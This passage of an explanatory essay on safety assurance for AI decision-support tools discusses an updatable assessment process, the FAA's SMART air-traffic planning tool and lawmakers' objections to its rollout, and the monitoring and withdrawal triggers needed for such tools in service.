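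Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to keep track of these assumptions. Evaluators use two diagrams, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how a design helps people anticipate events and stay in control in different scenarios. They record the resulting claims and the conditions under which each holds. They repeat the process at regular intervals to update the safety case, and when signals from operation suggest a claim may no longer be true.

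For the line A tool, one claim might be that an operator can confirm that a meter is frozen within four minutes. The evidence would come from simulator trials with two operators on duty. The company would repeat the trials every year, and sooner if it changed the display or if logged checking times began to rise. If it cut the night shift to one operator, who needed ten minutes for the check, the claim would be false even though the software had not changed. In the earlier timeline, the switches would then finish moving at 14:21, a minute after the line disconnects.

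The process depends on people writing down the assumptions that matter. If nobody records that the trials had two operators, the change in staffing will not look like a reason to repeat them.

### SMART, the FAA's traffic-management tool

In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that AI for the cockpit and the air traffic operations room was still in research and development. On September 21, the FAA started using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI-supported planning tool for flights at Washington's three main airports. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that it identifies likely congestion hours or days ahead and that FAA staff must review its recommendations.

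*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how a recommendation is reviewed. Specialists in Washington review the data and send proposals to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act on the proposals, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

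It is less clear which recommendations an individual controller can reject. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes The New York Times as saying that controllers can "heed or ignore" them. But a controller may have little choice once a local manager has accepted a recommendation, and lawmakers have asked the FAA whether controllers can still override it.

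On November 10, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, by the agency's figures, staff had so far rerouted 180 flights with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

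### Objections to the rollout

On the day the FAA launched its AI system, Don Beyer, who represents a Virginia district near Washington in Congress, called for its suspension (Beyer's office, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). A conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later eased some of his worries, Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. Beyer still joined more than two dozen lawmakers who asked for a pause in October, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*.

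Their letter, published by Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), says that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline staff had learned of the tool only days before launch or not at all. The lawmakers asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked what training staff had received, how the FAA records overrides, and whether it had consulted the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association.

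They understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use, but the FAA announced the expansion after 50 days. The agency may have had good reasons, but it did not answer the questions about testing and training in its announcement. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on November 24 that they had still received no substantive evidence of proper validation. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). If the reports are true, the retaliation is also a safety problem, because staff who fear it are less likely to report the tool's mistakes.

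Bedford, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, argues for the tool on the grounds that better decision-making tools lead to much better decisions. That is plausible for planning, where a person could hardly follow 200 data streams unaided. But the nurses' results show why the claim needs testing with the people who will use the tool.

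### What the published figures show about safety

The reported savings total about 30 hours of flight time and 14,400 gallons of fuel. They suggest that SMART can find useful routes, although the figures come from the FAA and depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They measure efficiency, but not how many recommendations staff rejected, how many were wrong, or whether rerouted flights overloaded controllers elsewhere.

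The sample is also small, at 180 flights over 50 days, or fewer than four a day. Even if none of the reroutes had caused a safety problem, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as 1.7 percent. Results from one region may not apply to the whole country, because weather and traffic patterns differ.

SMART still seems less dangerous than a tool that separates aircraft. Staff usually have hours to check its proposals, and a bad one is more likely to cause delay or extra work than a collision. Several groups also review each proposal, but this helps only if they check different things, and the extra reviews may add little if each group assumes another has done the checking.

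A joint test could examine this by giving SMART staffing data that are six hours old, so that it recommends sending more flights into a sector where two controllers have since gone home sick. The specialists in Washington would probably see nothing wrong, but the local manager should know about the absences, and the test would show whether the manager rejected the plan in time. Repeating it with heavier traffic and less obvious errors would show when the safeguard starts to fail.

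On November 13, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. Ryan reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a good reason to think SMART did not cause the failure. However, SMART's errors could still reach the system through people who accept a bad recommendation and act on it.

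### What to log in service

Testing before launch covers only the conditions the testers thought of, so the company also has to watch the operator and tool at work. For the line A tool, a monitoring plan might look like this, with illustrative triggers:

| What to log | What it can reveal | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|
| Each recommendation, the operator's decision, the time taken and the reason for any override | Operators who have stopped checking, or stopped listening | Operators accept six of ten wrong recommendations: suspend advice and retest |
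| Near misses, such as an overload relieved with under two minutes left | Failures that luck or a late correction has hidden | Two with the same cause in a month: stop using the tool for that task |
| Missing, late and conflicting inputs | Advice based on a partial picture | Half the meters in an area fall silent: stop advice there immediately |
| Changes in grid layout, staffing or weather | Operation outside the tested conditions | Any untested condition: require a second person to check the advice |
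| Software version and every update | A change in behaviour that nobody intended | New version fails the joint test: return to the previous one |

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* notes that reporting standards for trials of medical AI emphasise software versions, the interaction between people and AI, and changes in the data. It also warns that a fall in prescriptions can look safe even when patients are being denied treatment they need.

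Override rates are just as easy to misread, since a fall can mean that the tool has improved or that operators have stopped checking. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but the pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right. Reviewers need to examine a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones. Rejected advice is harder to judge because nobody sees what would have happened if the operator had followed it, although a simulator can estimate this. The company should keep these reviews separate from discipline.

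### When to withdraw the tool

A company should set the triggers before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict. Each trigger has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose operators accepted 20 percent of wrong recommendations in the simulator, and reviewers now examine wrong recommendations from live operation in batches of ten:

| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of ten | Chance of at least one false trigger in 12 batches, if the rate is still 20% | Chance of detection in one batch, if the rate has risen to 50% |
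|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 33% | 62% |
| Six or more | 7% | 38% |

The company could start an investigation at five and suspend the tool's advice at six. It would still need the other triggers, because a good tool might take years to produce ten wrong recommendations, and reviewers may miss some.

Some triggers, such as the one for silent meters, should act automatically, because a committee might take weeks. Others require judgement, and the operator on duty should have the authority to stop using the tool without first proving it is at fault.

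Withdrawing the tool can be risky if operators have become used to it. The company should measure how they perform without it before launch and again every year. If their performance has fallen too far, switching the tool off during an emergency could do more harm than leaving it on. The company would then need another fallback, such as an earlier version that has passed the joint test or extra staff on call, and operators would need more practice without the tool.
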